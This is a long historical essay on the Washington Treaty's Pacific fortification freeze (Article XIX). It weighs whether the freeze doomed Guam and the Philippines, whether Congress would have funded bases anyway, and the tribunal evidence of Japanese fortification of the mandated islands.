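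Captain Dudley Knox made the argument publicly in *The Eclipse of American Sea Power*, which the American Army and Navy Journal published in New York in 1922, according to the Navy Department Library's *Chronological Bibliography of Writings of Commodore Dudley W. Knox, USN*. *The Beginnings of Pacific Strategy*, a chapter of the US Army's official history available on ibiblio, summarises his conclusion that when the United States lost the chance to develop a proper base in the far Pacific, it lost all chance of defending the Philippines and any military backing for its policy in Asia. The point about policy also applied to Japan's promises about China in the Nine-Power Treaty.

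Captain F. H. Schofield (1923) made the same case in a confidential lecture to army officers, *Some Effects of the Washington Conference on American Naval Strategy*. He said that the United States had given up its new capital ships and its right to build bases in return for better international feeling, "but no one gave us anything." He also explained why a small defended harbour would no longer be enough. With its supply ships, the American fleet would number at least 600 vessels and cover 1,200 square miles of sea in cruising formation. If the fleet had to fight for a harbour on arrival, Japan could use its large army against America's few ships and so wear away the American lead in battleships.

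Even Hawaii was a poor substitute in 1923. Schofield said Pearl Harbor would have docks and workshops but no protected harbour large enough for the fleet, so many ships would have to lie in open water. He therefore counted San Francisco as the nearest real base to the Philippines. He also complained that the British had done better out of the conference. The Admiralty had decided in June 1921 to develop Singapore, and nobody at Washington proposed to freeze it, although he thought it fell well within the principle of Article XIX.

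### Equal words, unequal geography

The critics' reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. Article XIX made all three powers keep their listed islands as they were, but those islands were not equally important to each power.
2. Japan's main bases were in its home islands, close to the disputed waters, and Japan could go on improving them.
3. The nearest place where the United States could build freely was Hawaii, thousands of miles away.
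4. Japan could therefore take Guam and the Philippines before an American fleet arrived, and the fleet would then have no base from which to win them back.

Every step of this argument except the last follows from the treaty's text and the map. The last step is a military forecast, and the navy's own planners shared it. In July 1922 they concluded that Japan could take both Guam and the Philippines before the fleet reached the western Pacific, according to the army history on ibiblio. The garrison's job would be to hold out as long as possible and make the conquest difficult.

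Leonard Wood, the Governor-General of the Philippines and a former army chief of staff, protested that abandoning the islands would end in national dishonour. The war plan of 1924 then made holding Manila Bay the army's main task. But in 1928 the army estimated that Japan could land 300,000 men in the Philippines within 30 days. The defending force was 11,000 American and Filipino troops, some 6,000 native constabulary and twenty combat aircraft. In 1933 the commander of Corregidor wrote that sending the fleet out early, as the plan required, would be "literally an act of madness".

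Unlike critics who thought the islands were doomed, Schofield believed that the United States could keep Manila Bay if the garrison held it for two months, the fleet stayed ready, and the army kept a relief force that could sail at 48 hours' notice. He noted that the treaty did not limit aircraft or submarines in the Philippines and wanted more of both. He thought the freeze made defence much harder but left Washington some ways to compensate, if it was willing to pay for them.

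The freeze also shifted the focus of American planning from Guam to the Philippines. Planners had preferred Guam as the site for a base, but it was undeveloped and now had to stay that way. Manila Bay at least had a repair yard and forts, so the planners began to call the Philippines their most valuable strategic possession in the western Pacific. The defence of the whole region came to depend on the place closest to Japan's bases on Formosa.

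### What Japan gave up in return

Japan accepted the lower ratio and froze fortifications on its own outer islands, so Schofield's remark that nobody gave America anything is wrong as it stands. He conceded part of this later in the same lecture, when he said that Japan too had been "denied outlying bases" and was therefore building larger cruisers and submarines with a longer range.

The critics answered each point. Gardiner thought the limit on ships was a relief to Japan, which by his rather high estimate was spending nearly half of its national revenue on the navy. He also argued that scrapping the finished battleships was little loss, because most of them were too old or too weak to fight in a modern fleet. This argument is less convincing for the unfinished ships, which were new and powerful. The United States was scrapping more of those than Japan was.

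The freeze favored Japan because only the United States needed a new base to fight for the Philippines. Japan lost little by leaving Formosa's defenses as they were, since the island already had bases and lay only about 750 miles from the Philippines. An expedition from Japan itself could reach Manila in three days, while an American one would need several weeks.

Defenders and critics of the freeze disagree largely because they focus on different areas. Defenders consider the whole Pacific, where each navy was safe near home, while critics focus on Manila and Guam, where the freeze on Japan's islands did little to help the Americans. Someone who thought the United States had to protect the Philippines and uphold its policy in China could agree with the defenders about Hawaii and still consider the freeze a bad bargain.

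### The losses of 1941 and 1942

Later critics could point to the fall of Guam. Japanese planes from Saipan, in the mandated islands, attacked Guam on 8 December 1941, local time. *The McMillin Report*, by the island's governor, records that the first bombs fell at 8.27 in the morning and that the only guns larger than a .30-calibre machine gun were on one small ship, the *Penguin*, which sank that day. According to the National Park Service's *Guam in World War II*, about 400 Japanese naval troops landed north of the capital on 10 December, and the governor surrendered at six that morning.

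The garrison on Guam had 153 marines and a local guard, which O'Brien's *Liberation* puts at 80 men and Guampedia's *Guam Insular Guard* at about 120. Guampedia also lists 274 navy personnel, more than half of them non-combatants, and 85 Springfield rifles labeled "Do not shoot. For training only." Nineteen of the defenders died.

Hong Kong surrendered on 25 December, after some 17 days of fighting according to the University of Hong Kong's *Hong Kong's War Crimes Trials*. The Japanese army attacked across the land border from China. *10 Facts About the Battle for Hong Kong* (Cracknell, 2019) states that Churchill knew the colony could be neither defended nor relieved.

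The Philippines lasted longer, although military leaders in Washington generally accepted at the start of the war that the islands would soon be lost, according to ibiblio's *Strategy and Logistics*. Japanese troops entered Manila on 2 January 1942. No relief fleet came before the forces on the Bataan peninsula surrendered on 9 April and Corregidor fell on 6 May.

Gardiner's forecast of a fortnight was therefore too long for Guam and much too short for the Philippines. His estimate of three years was close: American troops landed on Guam in July 1944 and returned to the Philippines that October. But he had not foreseen the attack on Pearl Harbor, which crippled the battle fleet, or a war in Europe that took priority for American forces, so the estimate was close partly by luck.

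These losses show that the bases were weak and that help could not reach them in time, but not that the treaty was the cause, partly because the bases were weak before it was signed. In April 1919 Captain Harry Yarnell, a navy planner, wrote that Japan would probably capture the Philippines eventually, mainly because it now held the former German islands on the route from Hawaii. In June 1921 the Spectator's *Sea-Power in the Pacific*, a review of a book by the naval writer Hector Bywater, called Hawaii the only respectable American base in the Pacific. The day before Hughes announced the freeze, the New Zealand Herald (on Papers Past) noted that there were no fortifications west of Honolulu, so the five-to-three ratio already had to be discounted at Guam.

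Article XIX also did not restrict much of what the defenders lacked in 1941, such as troops, rifles and aircraft. The treaty had lapsed almost five years earlier, and Congress had since refused to fortify Guam, so it is unclear whether it would have paid for bases in the 1920s. Singapore also counts against the critics' argument. Britain was free to build there and built a large naval base, but the Japanese army captured it on 15 February 1942, showing that a base could still fall without a strong fleet and enough troops and aircraft.

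The case for blaming the treaty still has some merit. The freeze covered about fifteen of the nearly twenty years between the signing and the attack, which left less than five years for slow work on docks and forts. In 1934 the American army and navy commanders in the Philippines jointly told Washington that it would have to end the treaties that prohibited fortifying the islands if it meant to defend them. They evidently regarded the ban as an obstacle. But they also said that they needed more forces, and that better aircraft and faster ships had destroyed Manila Bay's value as a base, so ending the ban would not have been enough.

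### How historians have judged it

Several later accounts accept that the clause favoured Japan in its own region. The army history concludes that the bargain gave Japan a strong advantage over the Western powers in the Pacific because it virtually removed the threat from the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. A century after the conference, an essay in The National Interest described the net result as Japanese naval dominance in the western Pacific. The essay also maintains that Hughes was right to think Congress would never fund the bases in peacetime, so it agrees with the critics that Japan gained but disagrees about how much America gave away.

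Many Japanese officers did not think they had won. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes a faction around Admiral Kato Kanji, a colleague of the chief delegate, that resented the treaty limits and wanted a better ratio or equality. Their anger was about ships, so it does not disprove the critics' argument about bases, but it makes Gardiner's view of the treaty as the triumph of a single Japanese plan difficult to accept.

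The historian John Kuehn has questioned whether the treaty weakened the American navy. Pearlman (2010), reviewing Kuehn's book *Agents of Innovation*, finds that Kuehn proves the treaty left the navy stronger by 1941, even though it stopped battleship construction. Schofield's lecture suggests one way this could happen. Because the fleet would have no bases in the western Pacific, he wanted oil-burning ships that could refuel at sea, submarines that could stay in enemy waters for long periods, and more aircraft. Such a fleet was better suited to crossing the Pacific and retaking islands, but this did not help the garrisons of 1941.

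## The case that the freeze changed little

A third view of Article XIX is that the United States gave up bases it was never going to build. Hughes leaned toward this view because he doubted that Congress would ever pay for them. If he was right, the naval critics exaggerated America's loss, and Japan gained less than it seemed to, because it had accepted a smaller fleet in return for a promise not to build bases that were unlikely to be built anyway.

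In the 1966 thesis *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, Andrade considers it certain that Congress would have refused the navy its western bases even without a treaty. "Certain" is too strong, since nobody introduced bills to test the claim, but most of Congress's long record on naval spending, both during the freeze and outside it, supports Andrade's view.

### Before 1922

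For more than twenty years after the United States took Guam and the Philippines in 1898, no treaty limited what it could build there. Yet by 1922 its defenses and naval facilities in the Philippines consisted only of the Manila Bay forts, some modest repair yards and one large floating dock.

Guam had much less. In the late 1910s the navy built a battery on Mount Tenjo, a hill overlooking Apra Harbor, with concrete mounts for seven guns, a command post and a trench. On 18 December 1919 the Joint Army and Navy Board, which coordinated the two services' plans, asked for enough guns and troops to hold the island against any likely attacker, and for a first-class naval base in the harbour.

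David Walsh, who chaired the Senate Naval Affairs Committee and had spent years pressing for a bigger navy, wrote in *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (1944) that the treaty ended the plans for a base on Guam. He was right about the law, since nobody could build the base after February 1922. But the plans were more than two years old by then, and Guam still had no such base.

Congress could spend heavily on the navy when it was frightened. Under President Taft it had cut the yearly order of battleships from three to two and then to one, but in 1916, with Europe at war, it approved what the historian Roger Dingman, in an essay for the U.S. Naval Institute, calls the biggest naval expansion programme in American history. Another scare in the 1920s might have led Congress to spend heavily again, which is the best reason to doubt Andrade's certainty. Still, the 1916 programme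 was for ships, and the island bases received far less from it.

### Spending under the freeze

After the conference the navy abandoned the battery on Mount Tenjo. Article XIX did not require this, and the United States could have kept all seven guns in working order until 1936. A government that lets its defences fall below what a treaty permits is probably not constrained by it. But officers may have seen no point in guarding a harbour that could never become a base, in which case the freeze indirectly caused the loss.

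Congress also declined to build many of the ships the treaty allowed. Walsh counted the vessels each power laid down or funded between the conference and the start of 1929: 125 for Japan, 119 for France, 82 for Italy, 74 for Britain and 11 for the United States. The comparison is a little unfair, because it counts submarines and cruisers equally and the United States had finished the First World War with a large stock of new destroyers. But the pattern continued after those destroyers began to age.

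In 1930 a new treaty, signed in London, extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and the navy hoped Congress would treat the new limits as targets. In Andrade's account, a bill to reach treaty strength by 1936, at a cost of more than $500 million, failed. A smaller one, for $90.6 million, won committee approval but died when Congress adjourned. President Hoover opposed expansion, and on 12 September 1931, after a talk with him, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee told reporters that no wars were in sight. Japan's army attacked in Manchuria six days later. The attack did not immediately change matters. In 1932 the Senate passed a building bill by 44 votes to 21, but the House took no action on it.

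Spending on shore works is more direct evidence. The Navy Department Library's *Building the Navy's Bases in World War II* puts the navy's spending on bases in the mid-1930s at $10 million to $20 million a year for the whole country and all its possessions. Much of that money came from unemployment relief. In 1935 Congress appropriated nothing for naval public works. The notable improvement at Cavite in the 1933 fiscal year was a steel oil tank, which replaced an old tanker used for storage.

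In 1939 Admiral William Leahy, the Chief of Naval Operations, told senators that a really safe base at Guam would cost about $200 million. At mid-1930s rates, that was ten to twenty years of the navy's entire budget for shore construction. Congress was also slow to pay for Pearl Harbor and San Francisco, which the treaty did not restrict.

This evidence doesn't quite prove that the freeze changed little, because Congress made these choices when the treaties had made the world feel safer. Walsh thought they had "lulled" the country "into sleep". Without them Japan would have gone on building battleships, and Congress might have voted more money for both ships and bases. The navy's plans don't settle the question either. Time's *Six Naval Bases* reports that a board under Rear Admiral Hugh Rodman proposed two main bases on each coast, one at Panama, and one in Hawaii. The board proposed no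 bases further west, but the treaty had already ruled them out.

At least one senator, George Moses of New Hampshire, thought the freeze still mattered. During the debate on the London treaty, he proposed a reservation stating that Japan's higher ratio in smaller warships, 70 per cent, cancelled the ban on fortifications. He reasoned from the original bargain, in which Japan had accepted 60 per cent in return for the ban. The freeze nevertheless remained in force.

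### Guam after 1936

The United States could fortify any of its Pacific possessions from January 1937, so its behaviour over the next five years is a natural test of the third view.

The first serious proposal came from Congress. In 1938 the House Naval Affairs Committee, without any request from the navy, added a clause to a shipbuilding bill ordering a study of the bases the country needed. A board under Rear Admiral Arthur Hepburn reported that December with a list of projects costing $326 million.

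The Hepburn Board found Guam "practically defenseless" against a determined attack by any first-class power in the western Pacific. It thought aircraft, submarines, anti-aircraft guns and a moderate garrison would let the island hold out as long as its supplies lasted, probably long enough for help to arrive. The board also thought a strong base there would make a Japanese attack on the Philippines risky, and a full fleet base would give the Philippines "practical immunity" from a major attack. It recommended only maintaining what was already in the Philippines, since the islands were due to become independent in 1946 and American obligations to them after that were unsettled.

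The board put Guam among the projects that it wanted done at the earliest practicable date. What the navy then requested was tiny by comparison. The President's budget limit was $65 million for twelve air bases, and Guam's share was $5 million:

- $2.2 million for a breakwater;
- $1.9 million for dredging the harbour and clearing coral;
- $0.9 million for seaplane ramps, parking space and a small power plant.

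The White House did little to support even this. Evening Post's *Political Question* (January 1939) reported that President Roosevelt had denied approving the money for Guam. A spokesman added that whether to fortify the island was not for admirals to decide, because the question was mainly political and best approached through talks with Japan.

Time's *Windy Guam* describes the three days of argument that followed in the House. Opponents argued that improving the harbour amounted to fortifying it and would provoke Japan, since Guam is only 1,356 miles from Yokohama. Hamilton Fish of New York called it "a dagger at the throat of Japan". Opponents also feared that pushing the navy's line of defence westward would push American foreign policy westward too.

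On 23 February 1939 the House struck out the $5 million Guam item by 205 votes to 168, then approved some $60 million for the other eleven bases by 368 to 4. Members were willing to pay for naval bases by then, so their objection was to Guam in particular. This fits the third view only in part. Thrift explains much of what Congress did in the 1920s and early 1930s, but not its rejection of the Guam item in 1939.

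The vote may also have been closer than it looks. *Time* mentions a report that about 20 members changed sides in irritation when a supporter of the item asked whether they were Americans or Japanese. If that is true, the item would have passed by 188 to 185 had he kept quiet. This is only a rumour from the House floor, but a vote that one question may have decided is weak evidence that Congress would never have paid.

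Walsh also objected to reading much into the vote because nobody had asked Congress to fortify Guam. Carl Vinson, who chaired the House committee, assured members that the navy had no such intention, and Leahy told the Senate the same. Leahy estimated that making the island difficult to capture would cost $80 million. Walsh had a motive for saying this in 1944, three years after Guam fell, since he was defending the record of Congress and his own committee had chosen not to restore the item. But he was right on the facts. A House that refused $5 million for a breakwater and some dredging would surely have refused $80 million for guns and aircraft, but the President and his budget office had refused first.

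The navy asked for the Guam works again in early 1940, and the House again removed them, cutting about $3 million from the bill. Within months, after Germany conquered France, Congress funded almost every other base on the Hepburn list. Guam had to wait until 1941. In February, the House Naval Committee heard secret testimony on the Far East and unanimously backed developing Guam and Samoa as "lookout stations" for naval aircraft, according to Reading Eagle's *Island Bases Get Approval* (1941). The appropriation bill that included harbour works and a power plant for Guam became law on 17 March.

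Japan attacked less than nine months later. Building had gone much further elsewhere, and by mid-1941 the navy could operate aircraft from thirteen island and overseas stations. The Marine Corps had also formed defence battalions of 800 to 900 men each, armed with old naval guns and anti-aircraft weapons. In *Marine Defense Battalions, October 1939*, Maynard (1996) names Wake, Midway, Johnston and Samoa among the islands they were meant to hold, and blames delays in that programme for the Wake garrison's troubles. Guam's works were for seaplanes and shipping, and would not have protected the island even if the navy had finished them.

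### Singapore and Hong Kong

Britain faced the same choice under different rules, since it could build at Singapore throughout the freeze but could not add to Hong Kong's fortifications until 1937.

Britain did build at Singapore, but slowly. The Admiralty settled on the site in June 1921, and the large dry dock opened in February 1938. Ramsay MacDonald's first Labour government stopped the project in 1924, partly to set an example of disarmament. The Conservatives revived it within a year, and MacDonald's second government slowed it again after 1929. Work picked up only after Japanese troops fought at Shanghai in 1932. Histories often put the final cost at around £60 million, or nearly $300 million at the exchange rate of the late 1930s. New Zealand promised £1 million towards it and the Federated Malay States £2 million.

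An American base begun in 1922 might well have progressed like Singapore, with a pause whenever the party in power changed or money ran short, and it could have been only half finished in 1936. But Singapore also counts against the third view, because British governments were as keen to save money as American ones and still paid for a major base. They had reasons that Washington lacked, because Australia, New Zealand and India depended on the fleet that would use it. Even so, Singapore suggests that yearly complaints in Congress would not necessarily have prevented an American base.

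At Hong Kong, Britain's freedom to build made less difference. In the later 1930s the army built the Gin Drinkers Line, a chain of pillboxes and trenches across the hills north of Kowloon, and moved some of the coast guns. British planners had come to see the colony as an outpost that should hold out as long as it could, and they did not try to make it a major naval base like Singapore. Japanese forces were by then operating in southern China, and docks within reach of their aircraft would have been a poor investment.

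Neither Britain nor the United States built a major base in its most exposed possession once the treaty lapsed. They may have been less reluctant in 1922, when Japan was weaker and aircraft could do less damage. Their later reluctance suggests that such a base needed an early start, which Article XIX prevented.

### Whether the freeze shaped the refusals

The House's 1939 vote is weaker evidence because it followed a long ban on fortifying Guam. The treaty had kept the ban in place for almost fifteen years, and American officials were still discussing whether to renew it as late as September 1936.

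There is a reasonable argument that this history mattered. The opponents' main complaint was that works on Guam would provoke Japan. If the navy had started a base in the 1920s, it would have been familiar by 1939, and enlarging it would have been routine. Because the island was almost bare, even a breakwater looked like a change of policy. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, draws a related lesson from the Washington treaties, that existing agreements can discourage governments from making decisions needed for deterrence. Article XIX was no longer in force when the House voted, however, so the lesson applies here only if the habit of avoiding such decisions continued after the article expired.

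The other islands are the main evidence against the idea that fifteen years of prohibition had made building in the frozen zone unthinkable. Wake, the Aleutians and American Samoa had also been under the freeze. Congress authorised an air station on Wake in the same bill that left out Guam, although it did not provide the money until June 1940. The station at Dutch Harbor, in the Aleutians, was operating by the summer of 1941. Building on these islands met much less resistance than building on Guam, presumably because they were further from Japan. The fear of provoking Japan was also older than the treaty. Kato had told Hughes in 1921 that news of fortification on the American islands alarmed his countrymen.

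A base at Guam was also worth less in 1939, when the House considered it, than when Hughes traded away the right to build one. Congress had voted for Philippine independence in 1934, and the United States was preparing to leave Manila. That change had little to do with Article XIX.

Without the freeze, Congress would probably have paid for some defences or harbour work at Guam or Manila, late and in instalments, but not for a base that could support the whole battle fleet. Some guns and a dredged harbour might have delayed Japan longer in 1941, but they would hardly have changed who controlled the western Pacific.

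Even if that guess is right, the promise had some value to Japan. Japanese planners could not know in 1922 what Congress would do over the next fifteen years, and they had just watched it approve an enormous fleet. Article XIX removed a danger that was perhaps unlikely but would have been very serious.

### Kuehn's argument about the fleet

John Kuehn accepts that the freeze kept the navy from building bases but thinks this improved the fleet. In a 2009 interview on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog, he argued that the freeze spurred the navy to design a fleet that could operate almost without land bases. That fleet would advance island by island, retake the Philippines and then strangle Japan's economy. Kuehn was disputing the view of Samuel Eliot Morison, the best-known historian of the wartime navy, who held that the treaties left Guam and the Philippines defenceless and that the navy would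 have been better prepared without any treaties.

Kuehn first cites "U.S. Naval Policy 1922", a statement the General Board wrote soon after the conference on how the navy should work within the treaty. The Navy Department distributed it throughout the fleet. He then follows three programmes: the modernisation of old battleships, a cruiser with a flight deck, and a "mobile base" that would travel with the fleet. The mobile base is the most relevant to the freeze. Its centrepiece was the floating dry dock, which can lift a damaged warship out of the water in any sheltered anchorage and so could replace the dock that the navy was barred from building at Guam.

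Other evidence from the period supports him. According to Schofield, work on the new policy started as soon as the treaty was signed and occupied the General Board for several months. Dingman describes how Admiral Edward Eberle, the Chief of Naval Operations, proposed in 1925 to compensate for the lost bases with modernised battleships, longer-range submarines, more carrier aircraft and large cruisers.

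Much of this planning stayed on paper for a long time. President Coolidge told the navy to rank Eberle's proposals and cut its requests, and Congress authorised eight of the big cruisers but at first funded only two. The bill that included the cruiser with a flight deck failed in 1931. The navy finished a new type of floating dock in 1935, but towed it to San Diego. In July 1936 *What Auxiliaries*, an article in the U.S. Naval Institute's professional journal, was still proposing docks that could accompany the fleet. Congress turned down a floating dock in the regular budget of 1940, then approved it two weeks later in the emergency after France's defeat. Substantial funding for several docks came in March 1941. Kuehn allows for this delay, since he claims that the treaty produced the blueprint and not most of the ships.

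The treaty may have revived and enlarged the idea of a movable base, but it did not create it. *Movable Base*, published by the U.S. Naval Institute in 1904, proposed a base that could travel to the scene of operations, with a floating dry dock as its essential part. The navy towed its own large one to Subic Bay soon afterwards.

The loss of bases did not lead every officer to the same strategy. Schofield wanted long-range ships as much as anyone, but he did not favour a step-by-step advance through the islands, and expected one only if the services failed to prepare in peacetime for a fast relief of Manila. The island-by-island strategy that Kuehn credits partly to Article XIX took years to gain acceptance.

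The treaty's effects are also hard to separate from those of tight budgets. Acquisition Talk's *Agents of Innovation with John Kuehn* (2019) summarises Kuehn's later thinking as a more general claim that scarce resources push armed forces to innovate, as he believes they did in the German army after the First World War. Dingman likewise credits the combination of treaty limits and tight budgets. Scarcity did not always help. Kuehn blames the failures of American torpedoes early in the Second World War on completely inadequate testing, although the navy had the whole interwar period to test them.

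Kuehn's argument is also in tension with the rest of the third view. If Congress would have refused the bases anyway, the navy would have needed tankers, floating docks and long-range submarines with or without Article XIX, so the clause deserves little credit for them. The two can be partly reconciled. If money had been the only obstacle, the navy could have kept planning around a base at Guam in the hope that the next budget would fund it. But officers like Schofield knew that the treaty ruled out any new base west of Hawaii until at least the end of 1936, so they had to start designing a fleet that could do without one.

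## Did Japan secretly fortify its islands?

Defenders and critics of Article XIX both judged it on the assumption that Japan would comply. In the 1930s, many Americans suspected that Japan was secretly building forts and bases while Guam and Manila stayed as they were. If they were right, the freeze put the United States at a greater disadvantage than even Gardiner and Schofield thought.

Suspicions that Japan was secretly fortifying its islands were partly right. There is no good evidence that Japan broke Article XIX on the islands the article listed. On the mandated islands, where a separate promise banned bases and fortifications altogether, Japan was very probably mounting guns by 1939 and was certainly building military works by the end of 1940. The years from 1934 to 1937 are harder to judge, because the airfields and harbour works Japan was building then could have served trade as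 well as war.

### The listed islands

Japan began by complying, with its announcement in March 1922 that it was stopping work on the Bonins and Oshima.

The evidence for the next fifteen years is mostly negative. The prosecutors at the International Military Tribunal for the Far East, the Allied court that tried Japan's wartime leaders in Tokyo, had the strongest motive to find a breach. Brigadier Quilliam (1946), a New Zealand officer, promised the court in *Opening Statement* evidence of illegal fortification on the mandated islands, but he made no such charge about the Bonins, Formosa or any other island on Japan's list. In *The Military Domination of Japan and Preparations for War*, a chapter of the tribunal's *Judgment of 4 November 1948* (1948), the judges also found a breach of the mandate but none of Article XIX.

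The lack of evidence for secret fortification does not prove that there was none. Japanese officials told the court that many military records had burned at the end of the war, and by then wartime building had covered much of what stood on these islands in 1936. The treaty also had no inventory of the original guns. An extra battery built on Formosa in 1930 might therefore have been impossible to identify in 1946, though a large new naval base would have been much harder to miss.

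Even an airstrip on a listed island would have been a doubtful breach, as the Hong Kong aerodrome had shown.

Japan used the Bonins in its attack on Guam. The International Military Tribunal for the Far East's *Proceedings in Chambers* (1946) includes captured soldiers' diaries that prosecutors read out. One infantryman reached Hahajima, in the Bonins, on 27 November 1941 and found the bay full of large ships, including seven or eight warships. His convoy left for Guam on 4 December. None of the diarists mentioned forts there. This use of the islands did not violate the treaty, which had lapsed almost five years earlier and whose Article XIX had never limited visits by ships or troops.

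### Twenty-five sworn statements

Most of the detailed evidence about the mandated islands comes from people who lived there. On 31 October 1946 Quilliam gave the Tokyo court 25 sworn statements, taken that February and March. Eleven came from residents of the Marianas, seven from Truk and Palau in the Carolines, and seven from the Marshalls. Many had worked as labourers, foremen or labour suppliers on the sites they described.

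Quilliam called the statements depositions, but William Logan, a defence lawyer, replied that they were affidavits because no opposing lawyer had questioned the witnesses. He said the defence should have the chance to cross-examine the witnesses if the prosecution had no other evidence. Another defence lawyer, Somiya Shinji, argued insultingly that the islanders had little education and that some could not count or did not know their own ages. His more serious objection was that many of them had confused the years before the war with the years after it began. Sir William Webb, the court's president, admitted the statements and put off a decision on cross-examination until he had heard the other evidence.

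Somiya was right about at least some of the dates. Michuo Nachuo, a chief at Truk, said the Japanese built an airfield on Eten in 1937, with a gun, machine guns and a radar station. Alfred Milo, an assistant chief there, said there was radar on Moen in November 1939. Japan's navy had no working radar stations until late 1941, so both men had probably mixed up earlier works with wartime additions.

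Some of the measurements are also wrong. Vicente de Leon Guerrero, a farmer on Saipan, described underground fuel tanks that were 50 feet deep and about 1,800 feet in circumference. One tank that size would hold more than two million barrels, about half of the four and a half million or so that the American navy stored at Pearl Harbor in 1941. He may have meant 180 feet.

At least seven of the witnesses worked for the American forces that had taken over the islands, which may have made them eager to help. The prosecution also chose which excerpts to read.

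Still, several witnesses gave answers that did not help the prosecution, which suggests they were not simply saying what the Americans wanted. An interviewer asked Milo about one group of guns and pillboxes after another, and he repeatedly replied that they dated from after December 1941. Aukst Riumd, a policeman from Palau, said there had been no guns near the airfield where he worked. He had also supervised men carrying supplies to a gun emplacement, but said he saw no gun in it until March 1944.

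The statements are therefore good evidence that particular works existed, especially where the witness had helped build them. They are weaker evidence for exact years, because the witnesses were recalling them up to fourteen years later.

### Saipan before 1937

In *The Enemy*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the Marianas campaign, Philip Crowl leaves open whether Japan tried to fortify or garrison the mandated islands before 1933. He records that work began in 1934 on Aslito airfield, near the southern end of Saipan, and that Japan completed a seaplane base in the island's Tanapag Harbor in 1935.

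The tribunal suggested an earlier start. It referred to "indications" that Japan had begun naval installations in the mandated islands in 1932 and 1933. Two of the islanders' statements give those years for Aslito, but neither witness was well placed to know:

- Manuel Blanco, a blacksmith, dated the start of the air base to 1932. He was born on Saipan and may have seen the work begin, but he started his job with the South Seas Development Company, which ran the island's sugar industry, in 1934.
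- Wakamatsu Makoto, a Japanese chemical engineer at the same company, gave 1933. He first came to Saipan in 1935, so he must have heard the date from someone else.

Four other witnesses dated the airfield, three to about 1935 and one to 1937. These dates are closer to Crowl's than to the tribunal's earliest ones, so 1934 is the best estimate for the start of major work. The evidence for an earlier start is only suggestive, and the judges themselves called it "indications".

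There is less doubt about the seaplane base. Two witnesses, Antonio Angailen and Juan Ada, said the Japanese started a naval air base at Tanapag in 1935, and Ada recalled that they first bought up the farms in the area. Both called it a naval base, but they were speaking in 1946, after years of seeing the navy use it.

Crowl's spending figures suggest that the early works were modest. Japan is known to have set aside at least 14.5 million yen, or about $3.9 million, for construction in the Marianas from 1934 to 15 November 1940. That known total was less than the $5 million that the American navy requested for Guam in 1939 alone. An airfield on Tinian, in place by 1940, cost about 7.5 million yen. If most of that money came out of the 14.5 million, only about half was left for everything else in the Marianas.

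The known spending figures are minimums from surviving records and do not cover the Carolines or the Marshalls. A secret naval budget could also have paid for other work, but the known sums could not have bought a major fleet base.

### Peleliu, Tanapag and Eten in 1936 and 1937

Riumd gave the clearest account of the airfield on Peleliu, in the Palau group. He worked there from January to March 1936, carrying stones and digging holes for dynamite. The order came from Kajishima, a civilian official in the South Seas Government, Japan's administration of the islands. The field had no aircraft because it was unfinished. Francisco de Borje, a foreman for a phosphate company on a nearby island, said the airfield was built in 1939. Both accounts could be correct if the work went on for years, but Riumd's is better evidence of when it started because he was there.

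The strongest evidence of military construction before 1939 concerns the fuel tanks at Tanapag. Guerrero spent three months in 1937 as foreman of 30 islanders who helped build them. There were six underground tanks, four large and two small, with a pipeline to the pier and vegetation to hide them. Officials told the men that war might come soon, that the tanks would hold oil and petrol for ships, and that anyone who talked about them would be punished. Concepcion Blanco, who worked from 1938 as a clerk and telephone operator in the navy's construction department at the harbour, also counted six underground tanks and dated them to 1937.

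Guerrero got the size of the tanks wrong, but he had little reason to be wrong about their number or purpose, and Blanco's account agrees with his. Hidden tanks, secrecy and talk of war would be unusual at a trading port, even though merchant ships also burn oil. A fuel store for warships is an important part of a naval base, so this was very probably a breach of the mandate.

The case for Eten is much weaker. Nachuo dated the airfield, a gun of about five inches and three ammunition caves to 1937, but also dated the radar station to that year, which seems too early. The airfield may well have come first and the rest later. Other witnesses at Truk described military works that began in late 1938 or 1939.

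### Guns at Truk, Palau and Saipan

The accounts agree much better about the period from 1939 on. Sona Monukit, an assistant chief at Truk, said the Japanese installed three guns of about eight inches on a hilltop on Tol in 1939, along with a searchlight, an ammunition cave and two barracks. Ichiro Moses, from Uman, said they put two big guns and four small ones there the same year. Milo said they spent about a year building a dock, a road and a lighthouse on Moen, then put six guns of eight or nine inches nearby. Together, the five witnesses from Truk described more than thirty guns in place on ten islands before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

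Joseb Uherbelau saw the Japanese bring a gun ashore at Palau in 1939 for an emplacement on Babelthuap, the largest island. He worked on another emplacement from February to July 1941, where he helped install the gun and sat on it while it turned.

Three residents of Saipan dated guns there to 1939 or 1940, and a fourth dated emplacements to 1940. Crowl found a February 1941 record of 100,000 yen set aside for four reinforced concrete gun positions, to be ready by the end of July. These may have been for additional guns, or some of the residents may have given dates a year or two too early.

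Work in the Marshalls consisted mainly of building airfields. Ferdinand Smiz, a former surveyor's assistant on Wotje, said that about fifty Japanese labourers began building the airfield there in June 1939. More than 2,000 convicts came from Japan in October, but around November the Japanese sent them home and brought in about 1,000 Koreans and 2,000 Japanese labourers to continue the airstrip. Another witness described work on an airfield on Maloelap from 1939 to 1941. A third said that 3,000 labourers arrived on Mille in June 1941.

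Crowl writes that the Japanese navy formed the Fourth Fleet on 15 November 1939 and put it in charge of garrisons and fortifications throughout the mandated islands, with its headquarters at Truk. Despite its name, the fleet's main task was to defend bases. It divided the islands into four sectors and gave each a base force. Most of the combat troops for the Marianas arrived in December 1940, and from June 1941 their commanders were also planning the invasion of Guam.

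The existence of a command responsible for fortifications is consistent with the islanders' accounts, though it does not prove that every gun was already there. By 1939 and 1940, the evidence of fortification no longer depends on airfields that might have had a peaceful use.

Even then the Marianas were lightly defended. The main naval force on Saipan had only 919 military personnel in May 1943. Japan sent about 45,000 army troops to the Marianas between January and early June 1944 and rushed to build airfields and defences. The strong resistance that American troops met on Saipan that June is therefore poor evidence of what Japan had built there before 1941, let alone before 1937.

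### The "lighthouses"

In November 1940 Japan set aside a large sum for "lighthouses" throughout the mandated islands. These were naval lookout posts under a civilian name, and Crowl reports that each came with barracks, ammunition stores, a command post and a lookout station. Saipan had twelve, which cost about 1.33 million yen in total, or roughly 111,000 yen each. That was more than four times the price of one of the concrete gun positions Japan funded three months later.

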